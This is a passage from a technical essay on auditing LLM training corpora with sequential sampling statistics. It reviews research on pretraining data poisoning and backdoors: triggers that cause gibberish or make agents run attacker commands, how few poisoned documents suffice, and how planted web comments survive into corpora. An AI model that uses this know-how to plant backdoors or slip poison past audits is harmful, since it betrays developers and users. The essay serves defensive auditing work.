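The classifier is more useful for cleaning the corpus. If the developer deletes all flagged documents, the harmful share of the remaining corpus is 0.002%. Certifying a limit of 0.1% still requires reading 2,995 randomly sampled documents and finding none harmful, but the chance of that result rises from 55% to 94%.

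If the flagged documents stay in the corpus, the auditor has to bound both strata. The obvious way is to calculate a separate limit for each, using half of the 5% error level, and add the limits weighted by each stratum's share of the corpus. Suppose the auditor reads 2,000 flagged documents and finds seven hits, about the expected number. The upper limit for that stratum is 0.72%, which amounts to 0.036% of the corpus. The unflagged documents can then contribute at most 0.064%, and to show this the auditor must read about 5,480 of them without a hit. The total of 7,480 reads is more than the 6,300 that the ordinary betting audit needs on average without a classifier.

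Adding separate limits for the strata gives a looser total than necessary, because it allows for the worst case in both strata at once. Hait calculates that, with J equally large and equally variable strata, adding separate intervals produces one at least √J times as wide as a single pooled interval. Matching the pooled width takes at least J times as many reads. The extra reading is justified only if someone needs a limit for each stratum.

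### Multiplying wealth across strata

Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024), in *Sequential stratified inference for the mean*, developed a better method for election audits. If the corpus is exactly at the limit, the harmful documents must be divided between the strata in some way. Let a be the harmful fraction of flagged documents and b that of unflagged ones. Then

0.05 × a + 0.95 × b = 0.001

The auditor considers every possible division, from a = 2% and b = 0 to a = 0 and b = 0.105%. For each, the auditor plays one betting game against a using the flagged documents and another against b using the unflagged ones, then multiplies the two amounts of wealth. The certificate is valid once the smallest product reaches 20.

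The factors can be multiplied because each draw changes only one of them. If a and b are the true fractions, that factor's expected multiplier is 1, so the product is a test martingale. The auditor doesn't know which division is true, but the smallest product can't be larger than the product for the true one. The probability of a false certificate is therefore at most 5%, and the auditor doesn't have to divide the error level between the strata. If the corpus is over the limit, the bets are even less favourable.

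With all-in bets, 150 clean flagged documents and 2,845 clean unflagged ones are enough to bring wealth above 20, however the harm is divided between the two groups. If all the harm were flagged, wealth would be at least 0.98^(−150), or 20.7. If none of it were, wealth would be 20.01. For divisions in between, the product of the two groups' wealth is also above 20. The total is 2,995 reads, the same as without a classifier.

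Stratifying does help when there are hits, because a hit among the flagged documents sets the audit back less when a high rate was expected there. At the true rates in the example, with the best possible bets and division of reads, the stratified audit takes about 4,700 reads on average, about 500 of them from the flagged documents. The ordinary audit takes 6,300, so stratifying saves a quarter of the reads. For estimating p, the best division of reads between the same two strata saves almost three-quarters.

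The auditor can also use the results so far to choose which group to read from next. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic, 2026) proves that multiplying the tests' wealth remains valid when the auditor does this, provided each group is sampled separately, at random and without replacement. When several tests use the same ballots, the auditor has to average their wealth instead, because multiplying would count one lucky draw several times.

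They use this to check whether a party really won a majority of seats, without confirming every seat it reportedly won. In simulations based on India's 543-seat 2014 election, this reduced the number of ballots to check by a factor of almost 1,000. A corpus auditor could similarly certify that at least 18 of 20 sources are under a limit. If that were false, at least three sources would be over the limit, so the auditor multiplies the three smallest wealth values and waits for the product to reach 20. The certificate would place no limit on the other two sources, which could be entirely harmful.

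## What a certified fraction says about small numbers of poisoned documents

A certificate that at most 0.1% of 500 million documents are harmful still allows 500,000 harmful documents. A developer might accept that many explicit pages, but can't accept that many poisoned documents if a few hundred are enough to change how a model behaves. Several groups have tested how many it takes by training models on deliberately poisoned corpora.

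### How much poison the experiments needed

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to test whether poison in pretraining data survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. Three of their four attacks were backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only when a trigger appears in its input. One made the model produce gibberish, one made it repeat a private prompt, and one was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack had no trigger and biased the model's opinions.

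Every attack except the harmful-requests one still had a measurable effect after the chatbot training. The gibberish attack was the strongest, so Zhang and colleagues repeated it with less and less poison. It clearly worked at 0.001% of tokens, but not at 0.0001%.

A percentage makes poisoning a large corpus look hard, because even 0.1% of it is a lot of text to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, held the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grew. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random. Models of each size were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and twice as much data.

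The attack again made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Success was measured by how much the trigger raised perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise was above 200 for every model size by the end of training.

The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The attack worked just as well on the larger model, even though the poisoned fraction was more than 20 times smaller.

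Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues measured it before any chatbot training. They also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then almost eliminated it by training the model on 2,000 examples chosen to counteract it. Real chatbot training doesn't target a backdoor nobody knows about, so this test may make removal look easier than it is.

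Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant something more dangerous, a backdoor that would make an agent run an attacker's command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that issue commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest.

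In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of producing it, 48% of prompts would count as successes. The measure suits an attacker who needs only one success against an agent that meets the trigger many times. On a single attempt, the largest model produced the command 50.9% of the time.

The 92.7% also applies only to a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request. With a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, the largest model's rate was 10.5%, or 1.8% per attempt. Hu and colleagues used this weaker trigger to test lower poisoning rates, with one training run for each:

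| Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned documents | Prompts with at least one success in 32 | Successful single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The attack at 0.0005% succeeded on about 14 of 1,000 prompts, or about 22 of 32,000 attempts. The effect is probably real, since the same tasks without the trigger produced no successes. But the attack did slightly better with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, a difference that Hu and colleagues attribute to noise.

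### Does the count or the rate matter?

Whether an audit must read more documents as the corpus grows depends on whether an attack needs a fixed fraction of the corpus or a fixed number of documents. If an attack needs to poison 0.001% of the corpus, reading about 300,000 random documents and finding none poisoned rules it out for a corpus of any size. If it needs 250 poisoned documents, the number of documents to read grows in proportion to the corpus.

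The 2024 experiments can't separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the count, because every model had the same 100 billion tokens and a tenfold lower rate always meant a tenfold lower count. Their results do fit the later ones from Souly and colleagues. The gibberish attack clearly worked with 1 million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000 in the 2024 experiments, and it worked with 420,000 and failed with about 168,000 in the later ones.

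Souly and colleagues have the best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters, since they held it fixed while varying the amount of clean data. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where a hundredfold increase in clean examples barely changed the number of poisoned ones needed. Under a formula fitted to those results, the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, which is almost no growth. They warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

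In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned pretraining data to make models prefer one company or product over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and about 40 training tokens per parameter, so larger models saw more poisoned tokens at the same poisoning rate. At a rate of 0.001%, the preference shifted by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest.

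Comparing models that saw about the same number of poisoned tokens removes most of this difference. The 65-million-parameter model at a 0.01% poisoning rate saw about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% saw about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1 points. With ten times as many poisoned tokens, the two sizes shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The number of poisoned tokens therefore predicts the effect on these pretrained models much better than the poisoning rate does.

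The poisoned fraction predicts much less after chatbot training, when the largest model kept a shift of only 2 or 3 points at all three poisoning rates. Larger models lost more of the effect in these experiments, whereas in the agent experiments the backdoor was strongest in the largest model. Nobody yet knows which pattern applies to models hundreds of times larger.

The agent experiments also limit how far the figure of 250 generalises. Hu and colleagues tried 250 poisoned documents in five training runs, covering all three model sizes, and the attack never succeeded. With 50,000 documents and the rare-string trigger, it succeeded on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The poisoned shares were 0.07%, 0.025% and 0.01% respectively, so neither the count nor the rate explains the order of the success rates. Each of these results came from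 a single run, and chance has a large effect. Three runs of the largest model at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, differing only in their random seeds, gave success rates from 3.8% to 20.0%.

Adding clean data can strengthen an attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments with 5,000 poisoned examples and varying amounts of clean data. One model showed the planted behaviour 0% of the time without clean data and 98.7% of the time with the largest amount. When the total number of examples was fixed instead, the rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the data poisoned and fell to zero when all of it was poisoned. If pretraining works similarly, a lower poisoned fraction is not always safer.

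### A theory with two regimes

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, suggest why poison might be diluted in some conditions and not in others. They study the loss of general quality on clean text, rather than the success of a backdoor. In their own training runs, this loss grew roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction ε:

loss ≈ C × ε^a

A proof shows that the exponent a is normally 2 in a smooth model, where a small amount of poison moves the best solution by a proportionally small amount. Halving the poison would then cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so some other effect must be involved.

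One analysis uses a simple model in which each training example gives information about one of many features. If a feature has only a few clean examples, they can't outweigh a single poisoned one. In that case, lowering the poisoned fraction ε reduces the number of features affected, but not the damage to each one. If every feature has a great many clean examples, they dilute the poison everywhere.

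The exponents depend on a parameter q, which describes how often extreme values occur in the data. When the model discounts extreme values optimally, the exponent a is q/(q + 2) with scarce clean data and 2 − 2/q with ample clean data. For q = 2, these are 0.5 and 1, so reducing the poisoned fraction by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 10 when clean data is scarce and 100 when it is ample.

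This could explain why only the count mattered in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, though there is some evidence against it. A rare trigger hardly occurs in clean text, so almost nothing in a corpus of any size contradicts the poison. If that is why only the count mattered, an opinion about a much-discussed company should behave differently, because a larger corpus contains more clean text about it. But the count also predicted the results for Boeing and the other companies. Halder and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they call their own link to language models a modelling hypothesis.

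An auditor should plan around the number of poisoned documents rather than their rate. The experiment designed to separate the two supports this, and wrongly assuming that only the rate matters would leave large corpora unprotected. But 250 documents is not a safety threshold, because the agent attack needed more and a better attack might need fewer than 100. The largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used had 260 billion tokens, which is roughly 370 million web documents of average length. A corpus of 500 million documents is not much larger, but the Olmo 3 mix is about ten times as large.

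### The share of the corpus an auditor must read

Suppose an auditor reads n of N documents, chosen at random, and a corpus contains K poisoned ones. Any particular poisoned document stays unread with probability 1 − n/N. The probability that all K stay unread is at most

(1 − n/N)^K

Setting this equal to alpha and solving for n/N gives the share of the corpus that the auditor must read, without a hit, to rule out K or more poisoned documents:

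n/N = 1 − alpha^(1/K)

The formula is exact for K = 1 and slightly cautious for larger K. At the 5% error level, it gives these numbers:

| Poisoned documents to rule out | Share of the corpus to read | Reads for 500 million documents | Reads for 3.87 billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 475 million | 3.7 billion |
| 10 | 26% | 129 million | 1.0 billion |
| 100 | 3.0% | 14.8 million | 114 million |
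| 250 | 1.2% | 6.0 million | 46 million |
| 2,500 | 0.12% | 599,000 | 4.6 million |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 30,000 | 232,000 |
| 500,000 | 0.0006% | 2,995 | 23,200 |

For all but the smallest K, the share is close to 3/K, which follows from the zero-hit bound with K/N in place of p. Because the share doesn't depend on N, an auditor has to read ten times as many documents when the corpus is ten times as large, even though the attacker may need no more poisoned documents than before.

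Even an auditor who accepts a 50% chance of missing all 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 500 million must read about 1.4 million documents.

One person would need about 110 working years to read six million documents of average length. A model could read them instead, since Mendu and colleagues used one to label 3 million web pages. But if the model wrongly flags 1% of clean documents, a person must check about 60,000 false alarms, which is more than a year's work. If the model detects only 80% of the poisoned documents, the audit needs 7.4 million reads instead of 6 million, and if it detects none of them, no number of reads is enough.

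Even a successful search of this kind would leave most of the poisoned documents in the corpus. Among 6 million documents drawn from 500 million, the auditor would expect to see about three of the 250 poisoned ones. A developer with a reader that is cheap and accurate enough for this audit should consider running it on every document and deleting what it finds.

The poisoning rates in the experiments are shares of tokens, whereas an ordinary audit bounds a share of documents. In a corpus of 500 million documents, 0.0005% is 2,500 documents, and an auditor can rule out that many poisoned documents after about 600,000 random draws that all turn out clean. To rule out the same share of tokens, the auditor also needs about 600,000 clean draws, but must draw each document with probability proportional to its length.

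The poisoned share of tokens can differ considerably from the poisoned share of documents. The 2,500 poisoned documents in the agent experiment averaged about 200 tokens, while an ordinary web document has around 700. They made up 0.0005% of the tokens, so they were probably nearer 0.002% of the documents. An auditor looking for short poisoned documents does better to draw documents uniformly, because drawing in proportion to length favours long ones.

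### How much planted text reaches the corpus

An auditor can't tell from a sample of a few thousand documents whether K is 0 or 250, but evidence about how planted text gets into a corpus can at least indicate which values are plausible.

An attacker usually can't add documents to a corpus directly, and has to put text on the web and hope that the developer collects it. Graf and colleagues estimated how often this would work for text posted in the comment sections of other people's websites. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

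1. The page accepts comments. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl.
2. The comment is still there after software has extracted the page's text. This happened 71.9% of the time.
3. The page passes the developer's filters. They used the filters from Olmo 3, and 5.5% of these pages got through.

The product is about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting.

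The filters removed most pages with planted comments, but they also removed most pages with their original comments. Only 7.2% of the original pages passed, and Graf and colleagues found no significant effect from the planted text. A developer therefore can't assume that ordinary quality filters will remove poison. Some other steps do help. Automatically placed advertisements never reached the corpus, because the extracted pages don't include their text. Having a model rewrite the documents, as some developers do to make synthetic training data, removed the planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

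The 0.13% estimate covers one route and one set of filters. Graf and colleagues tested saved copies of pages and posted nothing on real websites, so they may have overestimated the number of sites that would accept automated comments. Attackers also have other routes. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would have been up to 0.27% of the data used for an earlier Olmo model.

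HALFLIFE measures how much planted text survives, not how much anyone has planted. If attackers tried to plant text on a million pages, about 1,300 poisoned documents would reach the corpus. Ruling out that many among 500 million would take about 1.15 million clean reads. If nobody has tried, K is zero. An auditor has to get evidence about attempts from elsewhere, such as websites' records of automated posting.

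Knowing the route could make the audit much smaller. Suppose 3.4% of the 500 million documents, or 17 million, came from pages with comments, and the auditor could identify all of them. Reading 1.2% of these, about 200,000 documents, would rule out 250 poisoned ones among them. The certificate would cover only comment pages. It would be worth having if the developer had good reasons to think the other routes were closed, but the sample is not evidence that they are.

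### Which claims a clean sample supports

Random sampling is good at detecting broad contamination. If an auditor reads about 3,200 random documents from the Olmo 3 mix and recognises no articles from the Pravda network, then at the 5% error level the auditor can rule out that the corpus contains the network's whole 2024 output.

A random audit can also check what a filter has left behind, such as whether explicit pages still make up more than 0.1% of the corpus, as long as the reader doesn't miss the same kinds of pages the filter missed. In these uses, the damage plausibly grows with the amount of bad text, so a low limit on the fraction of harmful documents is useful even though some remain.

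A clean sample of a few thousand documents is almost no evidence against a small planted set. If 250 of 500 million documents are poisoned, the 2,995 random draws behind a 0.1% certificate will miss all of them 99.85% of the time. A clean sample should therefore lower a 10% prior probability of such an attack only to 9.99%. The certificate's limit of 500,000 documents is 2,000 times the number that worked for Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues got their 92.7% with about 500,000 documents, though in a smaller corpus.

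Finding a poisoned document is much more informative than finding none. A sample of 2,995 would so rarely include any of 250 poisoned documents that finding one is good evidence of many more. At the 5% error level, one confirmed poisoned document in that sample implies at least 8,500 in the corpus.

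## A complete audit, from frozen corpus to certificate

The audit in this section is invented so that every number can be worked out. A developer has a corpus of 500 million documents, about the size of the Dolma 3 mix sample on which Minder and colleagues trained their larger models. The auditor wants to certify that the hit rate is at most 0.1% and then convert this into a limit on the harmful fraction. The chance that the final statement is false must be at most 5%. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) set the same limit for one common type of audit in statewide contests and allow 10% in countywide ones.

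### Rules written before the draw

The auditor starts by publishing a plan:

- Definition: a document is harmful if it encourages violence against a person or group. A news report or novel that only describes violence is harmless. If the reader can't decide, the document counts as harmful.
- Reader: one fixed version of a language model labels every document using a fixed prompt. A person rereads whatever the model flags and gives the final label.
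- Claim: the reader would label at most 500,000 of the 500 million documents harmful. The auditor therefore bets against K0 = 500,001.
- Error: 4% for the sampling and 1% for the reader's sensitivity.
- Bet: 80% of current wealth on each document being clean, with the same stake in the games against all other values of K0.
- Stopping rule: certify when wealth reaches 1/0.04, which is 25. The budget is 10,000 documents.
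- Test documents: 300 planted harmful documents, all of which have passed the developer's own filters.
- Unreadable documents: each one counts as a hit.

The 80% stake is the best constant bet if the true hit rate is 0.02%. At that rate, the audit takes about 6,700 documents on average and finishes within the budget 82% of the time.

The plan must include rules for difficult cases, written before the auditor sees any of them in the sample. Lin and colleagues say that anyone who uses their wildlife audit in practice must specify the possible labels beforehand, keep the random design and allow for expert error. A rehearsal helps find gaps in the definition. Colorado lets counties practise their election audits on files from equipment tests, and a corpus auditor could practise on another corpus.

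The 5% covers two risks. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US regulator of company auditors, separates the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample from other risks, such as failing to recognise an error in a document the auditor has examined. According to the standard, good planning and supervision can make those other risks negligible. A corpus auditor has less reason to assume this, and can use planted documents to measure the reader's misses.

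Giving most of the allowed 5% error to the sampling reduces the number of documents the auditor has to read. With the results below, an even split of 2.5% and 2.5% would have required reading 587 more documents and lowered the final limit on p only from 0.1066% to 0.1060%. The auditor has to choose the split before seeing any results, because picking the better one afterwards would break the 5% guarantee.

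### Drawing and reading

After the developer commits to the corpus, a random value is drawn to set the reading order. It can come from a public beacon or from dice. For Colorado's 2025 audit, officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting to get a 20-digit seed (Colorado Department of State, *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election*, 2025).

The chance of a hit under the tested hypothesis, m_t, starts at 0.1000002% and rises to only 0.1000014% by the end of this audit. The multipliers are therefore practically constant:

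wealth = 1.0008008^(clean documents) × 0.2^(hits)

In this invented audit, document 900 and document 4,100 are hits.

| Documents read | Hits | Wealth | Upper limit on the hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 899 | 0 | 2.05 | 0.446% |
| 900 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.446% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.301% |
| 4,099 | 1 | 5.32 | 0.147% |
| 4,100 | 2 | 1.06 | 0.147% |
| 6,000 | 2 | 4.87 | 0.134% |
| 8,000 | 2 | 24.13 | 0.101% |
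| 8,045 | 2 | 25.01 | 0.100% |

The last column comes from the games against other values of K0. It shows the lowest hit rate against which wealth has reached 25 at any point so far, so it doesn't rise after a hit.

To find the stopping time, the auditor takes logarithms. Wealth has to grow by a factor of 25 and also make up for two divisions by five, so the number of clean documents must be at least

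(ln 25 + 2 × ln 5) / ln(1.0008008) = 6.43775 / 0.00080048 = 8,042.4

This rounds up to 8,043 clean documents, so with the two hits, the audit stops at document 8,045. It would have stopped at document 4,022 with no hits and at 6,033 with one. A fixed plan that allowed two hits at the same 4% error would have needed only about 6,600 documents, but the auditor would have had to choose that number in advance.

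### From the hit rate to the harmful fraction

The reader found 291 of the 300 planted documents, or 97%. To get a lower limit on sensitivity, the auditor looks for the value at which finding 291 or more has a probability of exactly 1%. This gives L = 93.84%. The limit on the harmful fraction is then

p ≤ 0.1% / 0.9384 = 0.1066%

In a corpus of 500 million documents, that is about 533,000 harmful ones. The limit on the hit rate has at most a 4% chance of being wrong and L has at most a 1% chance, so the result has at most a 5% chance.

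The developer may have wanted a limit of 0.1% on p itself. The auditor can still try for it by sampling more documents, because the algorithm of Waudby-Smith and colleagues stops after certifying a claim only "if desired". Another 528 clean documents would lower the limit on the hit rate to 0.0938% and the limit on p to 0.1%. The auditor can't improve L in the same way, because the plan fixes the number of planted documents.

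The auditor should also consider what kind of documents the two hits are. Under the PCAOB standard, discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a broader investigation than discovering an error. If document 4,100 contained a planted trigger phrase, the limit on p would stay the same, but the developer should search the whole corpus for that phrase.

### If hits keep coming

If document 7,000 had also been a hit, the earliest possible certificate would have come at document 10,056, just over the budget. After 10,000 documents, wealth would have been 23.9, and the auditor would have had three options.

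The auditor can pay for 56 more documents and certify 0.1% if they are all clean, report the upper bound reached so far (0.101% for the hit rate and 0.107% for p), or stop without a certificate. None of these options raises the error above 5%, because the confidence sequence is valid at every document and its proof doesn't depend on the budget. Stopping without a certificate doesn't show that the corpus is over the limit.

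*Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) uses the second option in an audit that tests a model with paraphrases. The auditor sets the error level and budget before sampling, updates a lower bound after each test, and reports the last bound if the budget runs out. But a single failed test sets that bound to zero. A corpus auditor who staked everything on each document would have the same problem after finding the first harmful or poisoned one.

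Suppose the corpus had many more hits, with every thousandth document a hit. Wealth would fall to 0.0003 after 10,000 documents, and the auditor could not in practice issue a certificate for 0.1%. The auditor could still report an upper limit of 0.22% on the hit rate. The developer could then accept that limit, or clean the corpus and commission a new audit.

### What would spoil the guarantee

Suppose the auditor rereads document 4,100, decides it is satire, and changes the definition to exclude satire. Removing that hit multiplies wealth by five, so the audit finishes at document 6,033 instead of 8,045. The auditor may be right about satire, but would probably not have reconsidered the definition if the document had been clean.

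If a corpus is just over the limit and the auditor always finds a reason to remove the first hit, the first 4,022 documents still have a 1.8% chance of all being clean, in which case the corpus passes without a removal. The chance that the auditor removes a hit and wealth later reaches 25 is another 11%. The total chance of error is about 13%, more than three times the 4% in the plan.

If the definition is faulty, the auditor can still finish the audit using the old one. The resulting limit also holds for any narrower definition, since every document harmful under the narrower one is also harmful under the old one. A broader definition requires a new sample, and the auditor must have reserved part of the allowed error probability for a second attempt in the original plan.

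Some drawn documents may be damaged, extremely long or in a language that the reader doesn't know. Discarding them has the same effect as removing hits if they would have been harmful. Under the PCAOB standard, a company auditor may leave such an item unexamined if treating it as misstated would not change the conclusion. Otherwise, the auditor should consider other ways to check it and whether the reason for the gap casts doubt on management's integrity. In the invented audit, counting one unreadable document as a third hit would delay the certificate by 2,011 documents, so it would be cheaper to hire a translator. If more than one document in 1,000 is unreadable, the corpus can't be expected to pass until the auditor finds a way to read them. Unreadable documents that the auditor doesn't draw need no separate allowance, as with the missing ballots of Bañuelos and Stark.

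A developer could also commission five audits of the same corpus and publish the best one. If the corpus is just over the limit and each audit has a 4% chance of passing it, at least one will pass 18% of the time. The plan can prevent this by dividing the 4% among the five audits. Each then has an error level of 0.8% and needs a wealth of 125, which takes 2,011 more clean documents. This doesn't work if the developer hides the failed audits, so the auditor should register each audit publicly before the draw.

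### Deleting documents after the audit

Developers often keep changing a corpus after someone has audited it. Removing whole documents can't raise K, but it can raise the fraction, because N falls. If N' documents remain, the certificate supports only

p ≤ 533,000 / N'

Suppose the developer removes 200 million documents with a quality filter. The limit for the remaining 300 million is 0.178%, since the filter might have removed only harmless documents. It may well have removed many harmful ones too, but showing that would take a new sample.

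Large deletions are normal. In *Olmo 3*, removing duplicates left only a quarter of the web documents, so a limit of 0.1% certified before that step would have risen to 0.4%. Auditing the corpus after removing duplicates is much better.

Random deletion is less of a problem. If the developer trains on 50 million documents chosen at random from the 500 million, and 533,000 of the original documents are harmful, the expected number in the smaller set is 53,300, with a standard deviation of about 220, so the harmful fraction would almost certainly be below 0.108%.

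Editing documents, however, can raise K. The last stage of duplicate removal for Olmo 3 cut repeated passages out of documents, removing 14% of the text. If a page quotes a call to violence and then condemns it, cutting the condemnation could make the page harmful. The certificate doesn't cover edited documents, because their hashes differ from the committed ones.

### Repeating documents in training

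If the developer uses some documents up to seven times, the 533,000 harmful ones could appear in training as many as 3.73 million times. The effect on the fraction depends on what happens to the rest of the corpus. In general,

harmful share of training entries ≤ p × (largest number of repeats) / (average number of repeats)

where each use of a document is one entry and a deleted document has zero repeats.

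The fraction doesn't change if the developer uses every document seven times, but if only the best-rated 5% are used seven times and the rest once, each document is used 1.3 times on average and the limit rises from 0.107% to 0.574%. *Olmo 3* gives an example in which the developer also discards the lowest-rated 40%. With the middle 55% used once, the average falls to 0.9 and the limit rises to 0.83%, almost eight times the original.

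These worst cases assume that every harmful document gets the highest quality rating. That is unlikely for ordinary abusive text, but an attacker could write poisoned documents to score well on the quality filter. *K2-V2* instead based repetition on how many copies of a document the original data contained, giving a weight of 10 to documents with more than 1,000 duplicates. An attacker could therefore get a page repeated more by posting it on many sites. However, web documents with that many duplicates made up only about 0.007% of the training mix, so they could not have added much to the harmful share.

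The best solution is to audit the final training list, in which a document used seven times has seven entries. The auditor draws entries instead of distinct documents and reuses the label if the same document comes up again. A limit of 0.1% then applies to the training entries, and the auditor doesn't have to assume that the developer repeats the harmful or poisoned documents most often.

### Adding a new source

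Developers can add new data late in the process. The Olmo 3 developers finished preparing their scientific PDFs well after the other sources, and added them to the mixture after fixing the proportions of everything else. After the main training, they trained on another mix of 236 million documents, including many synthetic maths problems and reasoning examples. An audit of the main corpus would not have covered those documents.

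Suppose the developer in the invented audit adds 100 million PDFs. If nothing is known about them, all could be harmful, and the limit for the combined corpus would be 100.5 million out of 600 million, or 16.8%. The PDFs therefore need their own commitment and random draw. They also need their own planted documents, because the reader may miss more in long papers than in web pages.

If the PDFs pass the same 0.1% limit on the hit rate, the combined hit rate is also at most 0.1%. As with the batches of a growing corpus, the auditor can test each source at the full 4% error level, provided the plan sets both limits in advance. If the auditor instead reports whatever limit each audit reaches, either limit could be wrong, and the auditor must add their error levels. A developer who tests ten possible sources and adds only those that pass has the same problem as one who publishes the best of several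 audits.

A developer who expects to add unaudited data should aim for a lower limit in the part that the auditor samples. Similarly, under the PCAOB standard, the error that company auditors tolerate in the sampled part of an account should ordinarily be lower than in the whole account, to leave room for errors in the rest.

### Wording the certificate

A certificate should give enough detail for someone else to identify the corpus and repeat the calculation. It should also state which later changes it doesn't cover. For the invented audit, it could read:

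> This certificate applies to the list of 500,000,000 distinct documents with the SHA-256 fingerprint 4b7e…d913, which the developer published before the random value that set the reading order existed. Under version 1.0 of the audit plan, a document is harmful if it encourages violence against a person or group. The reader consisted of the model version and prompt named in the plan, which labelled each document, and a person who reread those the model flagged. This reader found 291 of 300 planted harmful documents. The auditor read 8,045 documents in random order, without replacement, and confirmed two as harmful. The auditor concludes that at most 0.107% of the listed documents, or 533,000, are harmful. For any corpus fixed before the draw, this procedure has at most a 5% chance of giving a limit that is too low (4% for sampling and 1% for the reader's sensitivity). This is not the probability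 that this corpus is over the limit. The result assumes that the reader finds harmful documents in the corpus at least as reliably as the planted ones. It counts each document once, regardless of its length or how often the developer uses it in training. It does not cover documents that the developer adds or edits later. If the developer deletes documents, the limit of 533,000 still applies, but the percentage may rise. The auditor registered this audit before the draw and knows of no other audit of this corpus.
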